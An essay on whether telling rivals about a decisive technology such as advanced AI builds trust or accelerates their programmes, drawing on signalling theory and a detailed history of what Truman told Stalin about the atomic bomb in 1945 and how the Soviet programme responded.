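# Telling rivals about a decisive technology: does disclosure build trust or speed up their programme?

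## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

A decisive technology is one that could give its first possessor a large and lasting advantage over rivals. The atomic bomb is the usual example. Some analysts expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be another, though Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that any AI system could give one country that kind of dominance. Whoever is about to gain such a technology must decide whether to tell rivals before using it, and how much to say.

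Disclosure means deliberately telling or showing a rival something about one's own technology, so it excludes leaks and espionage. The leader is the competitor that is ahead, the laggard is the one behind, and the gap is the difference in capability between them. A laggard that is told early may come to trust the leader or hesitate to challenge it, but it may also speed up its own programme or attack while it still can.

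### One breakthrough, four things to reveal

Suppose a government laboratory has built a program that can break into almost any computer network, and no rival knows it exists. The people in charge could keep quiet and use it. They could also tell the rival's leaders, stage a break-in on a test network, publish the results, or hand over the code. A company with the same program would have most of the same options.

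A disclosure can cover four separate things: that the programme exists, what the technology can do, when it will be ready, and how to make it. Nearly all real disclosures are partial, meaning they reveal some of these and withhold the rest.

Only the method directly helps a rival build the technology. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes a "data hazard", such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from an "idea hazard", where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. The fact that the program exists is an idea hazard. It affects how a rival allocates money and people, because a rival who knows that a technology can work no longer has to budget for the chance that it can't. This proof of feasibility shows that the technology can be built, but not how. It may shorten the replication lag, the time between one side's demonstrated success and a rival's equivalent.

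A rival that is told how well the technology performs mostly learns how large the gap is. But this information can also help the rival defend itself, as distinct from helping it build. If the rival learns which flaws the program exploits, it can repair them. Strategists use the term "clandestine capability" for a military tool that loses its value once the adversary knows enough to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts such tools with a new tank, which still works after the enemy has heard about it. Disclosing a readiness date gives the rival no technical help, but the rival learns how long it has left to catch up, bargain or strike.

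These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice, because evidence of what a technology can do tends to reveal something about how it works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures how well an AI system conducts cyberattacks, which could also be used to train a system to conduct them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on what government AI safety institutes should tell one another, raises a similar concern about the techniques testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Secrecy can also reveal information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

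### Channels and moments

The same facts have different effects depending on how they reach the rival. When leaders talk privately, outsiders don't hear any promises made and can't hold the speaker to them. Governments use this channel even where relations are poor. The Center for American Progress (2026) described American and Chinese officials preparing for a dialogue on AI that September despite a lack of trust between them. A public announcement also reaches allies, voters and every other competitor. In *Selective Disclosure*, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken (2021) lists the forms it takes among militaries, including speeches, parades, flyovers, arms shows, displays staged for foreign satellites and "leaked" press stories. A company can announce a system but withhold it, as the AI developer Anthropic did with its Mythos model.

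A demonstration is useful when rivals would not believe an announcement, but it carries a risk. Green and Long argue that a leader cannot deter an adversary with a clandestine capability it conceals, and that if it merely tells the adversary, it will probably not be believed. If it proves the capability, the adversary may find a countermeasure, and the leader would then lose both the military use and the deterrent effect. They suggest that the leader can avoid this, at least for a while, by showing the effect and hiding the mechanism. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked while feeding it false details about how.

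Unlike the other channels, shared data and inspection can continue for years. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rival states regularly exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on the capabilities of their unreleased systems. This would help each side judge whether the other is close to something dangerous, and would lay the groundwork for verifying each other's claims about their programmes. Inspection is the most convincing channel and the most revealing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that with too little transparency neither state can trust the other to comply, while with too much a state may prefer an arms race to exposing its secrets. Part of its proposed remedy is for states to keep their training clusters for advanced AI apart from the computers that run their military AI, so that they can open the training clusters to inspection without exposing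 the military systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that some checks reveal little, since a method for attesting how much computing power a training run used probably does nothing to improve anyone's AI.

The leader can disclose the technology before it has succeeded, between success and first use, or after first use. Before success, it has little evidence to offer, and the rival has the most time to respond, whether by racing, bargaining or attacking. Between success and first use, the leader can back its claim with a demonstration, but the rival has reason to doubt that a leader that no longer needs a bargain would keep one. After first use, the rival usually knows the technology exists, so the leader mainly has its method and intentions left to disclose. Military secrecy can settle the timing by default. Mahnken notes that an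 ordinary weapons programme is visible from its start, whereas a classified one requires a separate, later decision to unveil it, and that such choices often follow from standard procedures without anyone weighing them.

### Two hopes and two fears

Trust here is the rival's belief that the leader will not use the technology against it, or will keep whatever bargain the two strike. Deterrence is the rival's decision not to act because it expects to fail or lose too much. A hidden capability deters nobody. In the longer study behind the article, Mahnken argues that rivals who leave secret American weapons out of their calculations may become overconfident, perhaps enough to use force.

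One fear is that a rival will use what it learns to speed up its own programme. The other is that it will launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. An article in Lawfare describes how, for a country that falls behind in the middle of a race, striking the leader may be the last chance to prevent the other side's permanent supremacy. Patell and Guest, who survey analysts' views, note wide disagreement about how likely this is with AI.

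Deterring a rival and gaining its trust are conflicting aims. Deterrence requires the rival to think the program formidable, but the more formidable the rival thinks it, the more trust the leader needs to avoid an attack. A leader who tells the rival "we can now enter any of your networks, and we never will" needs it to believe both claims, but the first makes the second harder to believe.

### The security dilemma

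The rival can be alarmed even if the leader is not hostile. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy also threatened other states with a coast. Similarly, the laboratory in the example may have built its program to test its own country's defences, but the rival still has to plan for its use in an attack.

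Jervis works from Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Each hunter's first choice is for everyone to stay at their posts and catch a stag. His second is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to stay at his post alone. All of them want to cooperate, but each will do so only if he expects the rest to. Doubt is enough to break up the hunt, and a hunter who voices his doubts gives the others reason to leave first. States also face the problem that no leader can bind a successor, so even a sincere assurance may not last beyond the next change of government.

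The risk of disclosure depends on how much a state would lose by falling behind. Jervis observes that states able to survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. A decisive technology removes that safety margin, since the state that falls behind may lose its sovereignty.

Whether disclosure can secure cooperation by building trust depends on what each side would gain from betrayal. In a Stag Hunt, good information about the other side's intentions can be enough, because nobody gains by betraying a reliable partner. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Repeated play can make cooperation possible, but a decisive technology may be the last round. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race to artificial superintelligence as closer to a Stag Hunt, on the grounds that racing carries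 such risks of war and of losing control that even the winner does badly. A government that thinks it could win without these harms will see a Prisoner's Dilemma, and will suspect its rival of seeing one too.

### Why the rival discounts cheap words

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* traces some wars to each side having private information about its capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Rivals can also read the advice that strategists give in public, such as Mahnken's suggestion to hint at capabilities that do not exist so that a competitor wastes money.

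Costless talk can still be informative, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that it generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, costless messages carry no information when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, or when the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth, but they can carry some when the two sides' interests partly align. Two governments that both dread an accidental war can therefore inform each other through talk, while a leader who wants the rival to stay calm, whatever the leader intends, will find that much harder.

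The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest go through the types and find that a decisive technology makes most of them ineffective. One type is a sunk cost, which the leader pays now whatever it does later. In an invented example, a restrained leader gains 10 from being believed, because it avoids a preventive attack, while an aggressive leader gains the same 10 plus another 50 from dominating its rival afterwards. The restrained leader would pay up to 10 to be believed and the aggressive leader up to 60, so paying doesn't show that a leader is restrained.

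Tying hands, where the leader arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word, is more promising. For instance, the leader could make its promise in public, where voters and allies can punish it for breaking it. With these numbers, the penalty has to exceed 50. But voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a state that has achieved dominance has little need of anyone's good opinion. Patell and Guest also consider deposits that the leader would forfeit by attacking, such as AI chips housed in a country it does not control. Deposits don't depend on reputation, but powerful AI may make the leader so much richer that losing even a deposit that looks enormous today would matter little to it.

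They leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy anyone. Each doubt lowers the amount of reassurance needed to keep the rival from attacking. But trying to reassure a rival can also remove one of these doubts. They warn that new rules on the use of AI-derived weapons could suggest to a rival that such weapons are coming, and so spur the competition the rules were meant to calm.

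### Governments and companies

A company and a government with the same breakthrough face different choices about disclosure. A company has strong commercial reasons to protect its methods, but also to advertise its results, which attract customers, investors and recruits. It answers to its owners and to its country's law. It can promise not to sell a dangerous system, but it cannot promise how its country's armed forces will act. A government can make that promise, but *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, warns that policymakers may struggle to give other countries assurances if they are unaware of capabilities inside their own borders. Secrecy within government adds to the problem. Green and Long describe American weapons programmes so tightly compartmentalised that only a handful of very busy senior officials can see across them.

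Foreign observers may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the program with which the British company DeepMind beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated it as a sign of American state power because DeepMind's parent company is American. A rival's military may therefore see a product launch as a disclosure on the government's behalf, even if the company does not intend it as one.

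### What the leader cannot see

A leader cannot tell what effect a disclosure had unless it knows what the rival believed beforehand, and it rarely does. A rival that knew nothing learns that the technology is feasible, while one whose spies had already reported the programme learns only how candid the leader is prepared to be. Mahnken accordingly thinks that revealing capabilities effectively would take a dedicated intelligence effort to find out what the competitor knows about American programmes and how its bureaucracy is likely to react.

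A rival's reaction is hard to interpret. A rival that speeds up after an announcement may have planned to do so anyway, and one that seems unmoved may be hiding its response. Even in the stealth case, which Green and Long count as a success, the evidence is a 1988 American intelligence assessment that found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. They say only that the revelation "may have" also deterred the Soviet Union. Mathematical models of how competitors in a technology race trade speed against caution avoid this difficulty by specifying what each side knows. Leaders have to guess, as Harry Truman did when he mentioned a new weapon to Joseph Stalin at Potsdam in 1945, unaware of how much Soviet spies had already reported.

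## What the United States told Stalin about the atomic bomb in 1945

Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam took about a minute. By then American and British scientists and officials had argued for more than a year over what to tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany and likeliest postwar rival. Two weeks before the conference, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had suggested that Truman tell Stalin much more than he eventually did.

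### Bohr's case for an early approach

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government then told him about the secret Anglo-American bomb project. He soon began urging both governments to raise the subject with their allies. He wrote to Churchill in May 1944 and talked at length with Roosevelt that August. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes much of the memorandum he gave Roosevelt and parts of another from March 1945.

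Bohr expected the lead to be temporary, because scientists would find simpler ways to make the explosive material and any country with a large industry could then build bombs. To prevent a secret competition, governments would have to open their laboratories and factories to one another to a degree they would never normally accept, and they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security. They would first need to trust each other, and Bohr thought the shared danger could create that trust if the leading country raised it while the countries were still allies and the weapon was unfinished. If it waited until its programme was far advanced, he warned, the approach would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

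Bohr proposed to disclose very little at first. Each government would only have to ask the others what they would do if physicists achieved what was already common knowledge in outline. Physicists who had known each other before the war could make the first contact without committing anyone. Bohr also expected to learn something from the replies, because governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede.

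The difficulty was Bohr's eventual scheme, which would have opened every major technical enterprise, military and industrial, to international control. Stalin's government would have had to agree to this, and Bohr left it to statesmen to judge whether that was politically possible.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short aide-mémoire on the atomic project, which the British code-named "Tube Alloys" (Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They rejected the idea of informing "the world" with a view to international control, although Bohr had suggested only early consultation among the wartime allies. They also agreed that their two countries would go on collaborating after Japan's defeat, and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".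 The aide-mémoire was so secret that after Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, which reached him with the covering note *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, was appalled by what he understood of Roosevelt's thinking. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush records telling Stimson that the president seemed to believe he and Churchill could keep the technology to themselves and so control the peace of the world. Bush thought this approach might push Russia to make "extraordinary efforts" in secret and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. He thought there would be less danger of a secret race if all countries exchanged their science freely.

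### The advice Truman received

By the time Truman became president in April 1945, Stimson saw the bomb as a source of leverage over Moscow. According to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Stimson called it the "master card" of American diplomacy in his diary that May, and he wondered whether it would be ready when Truman met Stalin in July. Truman told a former ambassador to Moscow that he wanted to delay the meeting until after the first test. Historians still dispute whether Truman hoped to intimidate the Soviets with the bomb.

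Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on using the bomb and on postwar policy. At its meeting of 31 May, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the test, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. They would have learned that the bomb existed, when it was ready and how powerful it was, but not how to make it. Most members preferred to protect the American monopoly for the time being, though they accepted that it could not last. On 6 June, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Stimson told Truman that the committee wanted secrecy until after the first bombing of Japan. The two men agreed that Truman would stall if anyone raised the subject at Potsdam, and that the United States might later trade technical information for Russian concessions.

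Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. On 11 June, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, since Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. The report's advice depended on whether international control was achievable.

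The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that if the United States wanted an international agreement to prevent nuclear war, the way it first revealed the bomb to the world was of "great, perhaps fateful importance". A country that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others to renounce it. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the Allied countries, so that the United States could later say it had the weapon but had not used it.

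Franck's group thought that if international control was unachievable, an early bombing of Japan made even less sense, because it would immediately set off an unlimited arms race. They expected the United States to have a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and thought that until then it should want other countries to enter the race reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork", without definite knowledge that the "thing does work". This argument also counts against the demonstration they had just recommended, which would have given other countries that knowledge even if no agreement followed.

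Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a cover sheet criticising the report. He wrote that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring, in effect treating the bombing as a form of disclosure.

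Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's scientific panel with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) saw no acceptable alternative to military use, but advised the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about its progress before using the bomb and ask for suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee reversed its earlier position and concluded, according to the Atomic Archive's summary, that Truman should mention at the conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan.

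Stimson saw Truman on 3 July and described his advice to British and Canadian colleagues the next day, at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1945). If Truman said nothing and the United States dropped the bomb a few weeks later, the silence might badly damage frankness among the three great allies. So Truman should watch the atmosphere. If the others were being frank on other questions, he might tell Stalin four things:

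- the United States was developing atomic fission for war and had made good progress;
- it would soon try to use a weapon, which might not work;
- if it did work, the allies would have to discuss how to handle the technology in the interests of peace;
- if Stalin pressed for details, Truman was not prepared to go further for now.

### Potsdam, 17 to 24 July

The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, succeeded in New Mexico on 16 July, the day before the Potsdam conference opened. Nobody made an official record of the conversations that followed about telling Stalin, so the State Department's *Editor's Note* relies on diaries and memoirs. When Stimson told Churchill about the test on the 17th, Churchill was "strongly inclined against any disclosure", and Stimson argued with him at some length.

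Truman had decided by lunch on 18 July to tell Stalin about the bomb, though he thought of waiting until the end of the conference. Churchill advised him to present the news as the result of the test, so that if Stalin asked why he had not been told before, Truman could answer that the Americans had only just found out. In a note to his cabinet, which the State Department reprints, Churchill reported that he had not resisted telling Stalin the "simple fact" of the weapon, and that Truman was determined to refuse any particulars.

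Stimson, meanwhile, was losing his earlier conviction. The Soviet police state in occupied Germany had shaken him, and on 19 July he dictated a paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, which he gave to Truman two days later. In it he doubted that any world organisation could control atomic energy if one of its leading members was a government run through secret police. He also thought an agreement with an autocrat might lapse under his successor. He therefore advised that the United States "go slowly in any disclosures" and look for ways to use its head start, and the Russian wish to share in the discovery, to bring about freedom inside Russia. Truman said he agreed, although Stimson had warned him that the paper did not contain his matured opinions.

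Churchill moved the other way after reading, on 22 July, the full report on the test by General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. He now understood why Truman had been so firm with the Russians the day before. According to Stimson's diary, quoted by the State Department, Churchill no longer worried about informing the Russians and was inclined to use the information as an argument in the negotiations. He, Stimson and their two advisers all agreed that the Americans should at least say that they were working on the weapon and meant to use it. Stimson's original reason for telling Stalin was to protect frankness between allies, but Churchill came to support it because he thought it would strengthen the West's bargaining position.

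Truman spoke to Stalin on 24 July, while the leaders stood around after the plenary session. Accounts differ even over whether Stalin said anything.

| Witness | How he knew | What Truman said | How Stalin responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | He was the speaker | "a new weapon of unusual destructive force" | Glad to hear it; hoped for "good use" against the Japanese |
| James Byrnes, secretary of state | Truman told him afterwards | A new bomb "far more destructive than any other known bomb", which the Americans would use very soon unless Japan surrendered | Glad to hear it; hoped they would use it |
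| Admiral William Leahy | Saw Truman walk over; heard the reply from him later | "a powerful weapon, more potent than anything yet seen in war" | No particular interest |
| Churchill | Watched from about five yards away | Not reported | Seemed delighted; asked no question |
| Anthony Eden, British foreign secretary | Stood nearby | Not reported | "Thank you" |
| Stalin's interpreter | Translated the exchange | Not reported | Nodded and said nothing |

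The first four accounts come from the State Department's compilation and the last two from the historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Truman and Byrnes disagree on whether Truman said "weapon" or "bomb". None of the accounts has Truman calling it atomic or mentioning that the allies would need to discuss it after the war, which was the part of Stimson's script that gave Stalin something to respond to.

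Truman knew what he was leaving out. In *Personal diary*, Truman (1945) wrote the next day of "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world". He was determined to give no particulars, which partly explains the omission, but Byrnes later gave another reason. In 1958 he told the historian Herbert Feis that he had come to think Soviet entry into the Pacific war would be catastrophic for the United States and China. He said the Americans agreed to tell Stalin about the bomb only in passing because Stalin might enter the war sooner if he grasped what it could do. Byrnes was speaking thirteen years after the events, and his words come from a Russian book quoted in a footnote to the National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security* (1945). But a journal his assistant kept at Potsdam supports his account. On 24 July the assistant recorded that Byrnes hoped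 Japan would surrender after the atomic bomb, before Russia could get in "so much on the kill" and press its claims against China.

### What Stalin made of it

Truman and Churchill thought Stalin had not understood the significance of Truman's remark. But Stalin had been signing papers on his own country's bomb project since 1942, and his spies had reported that a test was coming. Holloway has no doubt that Stalin had been briefed on the bomb, but guesses that the remark still surprised him and came as "a bit of a political shock".

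The Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomats Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko all wrote in their memoirs that Stalin reacted by saying something like "we will have to speed up our project". They took him to mean that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. If they were right, Truman's hint set off the race that Bohr wanted to prevent. However, all three wrote after Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb, when it would have been natural to remember Stalin as quick to understand the hint.

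The documents point to Hiroshima, rather than the hint, as the turning point for the Soviet project. In May 1945 its leaders had asked for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. The decree that made the bomb a crash programme came on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The hint does not seem to have changed Soviet plans against Japan either. According to another memoir, the chief of the general staff passed on word of a more destructive American bomb, but the army did not change the date of its attack. Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima. So the bombing, two weeks after the hint, hurried the Soviet Union into the war, which Byrnes had wanted to avoid.

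### Stimson's September memorandum

By September Stimson had reversed the advice he gave at Potsdam. In his covering letter to the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that he still hoped for a freer Russia but had concluded that using the bomb as leverage would not produce one, because Moscow would resent the demand so much that it would become less likely to change.

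Stimson's memorandum of 11 September compared two risks. Approaching the Soviet Union early might help it get the bomb a little sooner. Waiting would mean negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would deepen Soviet suspicion and inspire an all-out effort to build one. Stimson judged waiting to be the greater risk. He cared less about whether the Russians needed four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded, and he thought an embittered rival was unlikely ever to sign the kind of covenant the world would need.

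Stimson recommended that the United States, with British backing, make a direct offer to the Soviet Union to control the bomb and limit its use. The United States might stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three countries could share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson wanted to make the offer before any threats had damaged the chances of agreement, and to keep it out of any large conference, where he expected loose debate that the Soviets would not take seriously.

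By halting production, as Stimson proposed, the United States would have given up part of its lead, so Moscow would have had some reason to believe the offer was sincere. But his proposal included no inspections, and the impounded bombs would have stayed in the United States. He also did not answer the objection he had raised in July, that an agreement with one autocrat might not outlast his rule. To argue that the offer would build trust, he relied on the maxim that the way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him.

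### How the Cabinet came to debate a different question

Truman discussed the atomic bomb with his Cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) records that Stimson began by saying there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would hand over everything and receive nothing, and why it should not then hand over all its other weapons too. The attorney general wanted to go on carrying a big stick. Truman clarified that he was considering exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial know-how.

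The official history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes the Cabinet as "unenthusiastic", but the meeting notes show more support for Stimson than that suggests. Six speakers agreed with him outright, three opposed him, and another three wanted to delay or study the matter further. It is unclear what the six thought they were agreeing to, because hardly anyone discussed an approach to Moscow.

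Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, later tried to correct the record, reminding Truman in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had never proposed revealing how to produce the bombs. By then a garbled version of the proposal had leaked. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a *New York Times* report that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wanted to reveal "the secret of the atomic bomb" to Russia. Polls that month found that some 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries. The polls were a fair measure of opinion on the leaked version, but they are weak evidence of how voters would have received an offer to stop building bombs if the Russians did too.

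Truman told Stimson that he agreed with taking Russia into American confidence, but he never committed to the plan. On 3 October he told Congress that he would open discussions with Britain and Canada, and left out the Soviet Union. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the bomb's engineering details. Soviet officials could follow all this in the press. A digest by their news agency, TASS, included a Washington newspaper's prediction that a statement by Truman would look like pressure and set the Russians to work on a bomb "with redoubled energy".

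In November the American, British and Canadian leaders chose to work through the United Nations, which Bush had proposed and Stimson had advised against. Byrnes liked this route because it put off dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance. The decision led to the Baruch Plan for international control in 1946.

### Would candour have built trust?

Stimson's prediction about the weapon on the hip held up well in the short run. Byrnes went to the London conference of foreign ministers that September counting on the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference achieved little. Holloway describes a deliberate Soviet policy of refusing to make concessions, so that the Americans would gain no diplomatic advantage from their monopoly. Stalin reproached Molotov for being too soft on the West.

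Candour might not have worked. Holloway says he began his book close to Bohr's view and ended by abandoning it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him, and that neither leader would have shared Bohr's view of the weapon as a common threat. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), likewise think Stalin was set on having the bomb after Hiroshima and had little interest in international control.

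Much of the evidence supports them. The Soviet project began during the war, before any American disclosure or threat. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, and was investing in rockets, radar and jets as well as the bomb. His security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, had at first suspected that reports from Soviet agents in Britain were a trap because they were too good, so the Soviet government was unlikely to take an American president at his word.

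Those who think a chance was lost can point out that the Soviet project was small until Hiroshima and that little was tried. Apart from Byrnes's proposal in December 1945 to set up a UN commission, Holloway finds no discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from August 1945 until the UN negotiations opened in June 1946. The Nuclear Museum suggests that the decision not to share atomic secrets may have contributed to the arms race. In 1950 Bohr still thought that great opportunities had been missed. But nobody made the attempt, so this evidence cannot show how Stalin would have responded.

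The more modest claim, that candour would have left less bitterness even if both countries still built bombs, is easier to defend. Holloway accepts a version of it. He thinks Truman should have said that both countries were working on the bomb, that the United States meant to use it on Japan and that the two countries must talk about it after the war. Telling Stalin "what he already knew" might, in Holloway's view, have somewhat reduced the damage the bomb did to their relations. He concedes that Stalin would probably have taken a bare announcement, with all details refused, as a threatening way of saying that the Americans had something he lacked. He still concludes that the fuller statement "would have been a better move".

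The worry about a bare announcement applies fully to Truman's remark. He gave Stalin grounds for alarm by telling him that the United States had a weapon more powerful than any other while keeping the rest to himself. He proposed no talks, offered no restraint and did not even name the weapon, though doing so might have balanced the alarm. Stalin knew far more than Truman supposed, so he could also tell how much Truman was holding back. After Hiroshima it was too late to tell Stalin about the bomb in advance, and any approach would have looked coercive, as Bohr had warned.

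Truman's hint probably did little harm, since only the memoirs connect it with a faster Soviet programme. It also served Churchill's and Byrnes's narrow purposes by giving Truman an answer to any later complaint and keeping Stalin from hurrying into the Pacific war. But it did not build trust, which was the reason Stimson and the scientists had wanted to tell Stalin, and thirteen days later the destruction of Hiroshima showed him what Truman had left out.

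## How proof that a technology works speeds up a rival

After Hiroshima every government had proof that atomic bombs worked, and such proof changes what a rival's ministers are willing to pay for.

Suppose a programme would cost the rival 100 and bring it 300 if it succeeded. Ministers who think there is only a one-in-four chance that the technology is possible will value the programme at 75 at most and turn it down. Then the leader demonstrates the technology. The rival's engineers may still fail, but the ministers now know the technology is possible, and they will approve the programme if they think their engineers have a better than one-in-three chance of success. Ministers who had put the odds that it was possible at nine in ten would already have been funding the programme, so a demonstration matters most to a sceptical government.

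The Americans had to produce this proof themselves. In his official history of their bomb project, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote that they needed a working chain reaction to convince the military and the more sceptical scientists that the idea was not a "pipe dream". They achieved one in Chicago in December 1942.

A demonstration can also show a rival which lines of work to drop. The Americans built two kinds of uranium-enrichment plant as well as reactors to make plutonium, partly because they could not be sure which would work. A rival that learns which approach succeeded can skip the rest, and any further detail the leader publishes saves it more work. If it learns only that some approach succeeded, it still has a reason to keep looking after its first failure. The leader's result also helps the rival's scientists win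 money and priority for work they have been trying to fund for years.

The replication lag does not measure how much time a rival gained from the leader's success. A rival that succeeds four years after the leader may have gained ten years or none, depending on when it would have succeeded alone. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls the way one success speeds up others a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier Roger Bannister broke in May 1954. John Landy ran an even faster mile seven weeks later, but he had been running miles in about 4:02 since 1952, so he might well have broken four minutes that summer without Bannister.

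### The Soviet crash programme

The Soviet decree of 20 August 1945 put the bomb project under a Special Committee chaired by Beria. A new agency under Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war, was to build the mines, plants and laboratories. The following January Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, not to bother with small-scale work. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway cites a 1950 American intelligence estimate that put the workforce at 330,000 to 460,000 people, most of them mining uranium.

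The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test in New Mexico. Hardly anyone in Washington had expected it so soon. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Michael Gordin collects the forecasts that American officials and scientists made while the United States still had a monopoly.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
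|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, military head of the American project | September 1945 | In seven to ten years, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps in six years |
| Groves again | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In five years, so about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | In 1952 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 1970 |
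| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Less than a year before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still failed to predict when it would happen. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* reports that estimates were generally off by one to four years.

The people who knew most tended to give the highest estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need. Groves had a reason he could not share, which was that an Anglo-American trust he ran had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also doubted that a country in ruins could build a whole new industry. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage and the wrecked economy were in fact what slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves did not account for Stalin, who could send prospectors across Central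 Asia, strip factories from occupied Europe and let civilians go without, all at once. The forecasters had mostly considered how hard the bomb was to make, and underestimated how much a frightened dictator would spend on it.

The request for only about 400 extra staff in May 1945 suggests that Hiroshima caused a great deal of that spending. The destruction of the city also removed any remaining doubt about the spies' reports. But the bombing showed that the Americans would use the weapon as well as that it worked, and nobody can say how Stalin would have reacted to news only that it worked. His agents would have given him that news within weeks of the New Mexico test even if no bomb had fallen on Japan. So the bombing probably brought the crash programme forward, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no Soviet bomb without it.

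The proof that an atomic bomb worked also did not let the Soviet Union build one faster than the United States had. Gordin says the American project took three and a half years, and notes that no later country has done it faster. Soviet scientists got their funding because the bomb was known to be possible, but they still had to find the uranium.

### The Smyth Report

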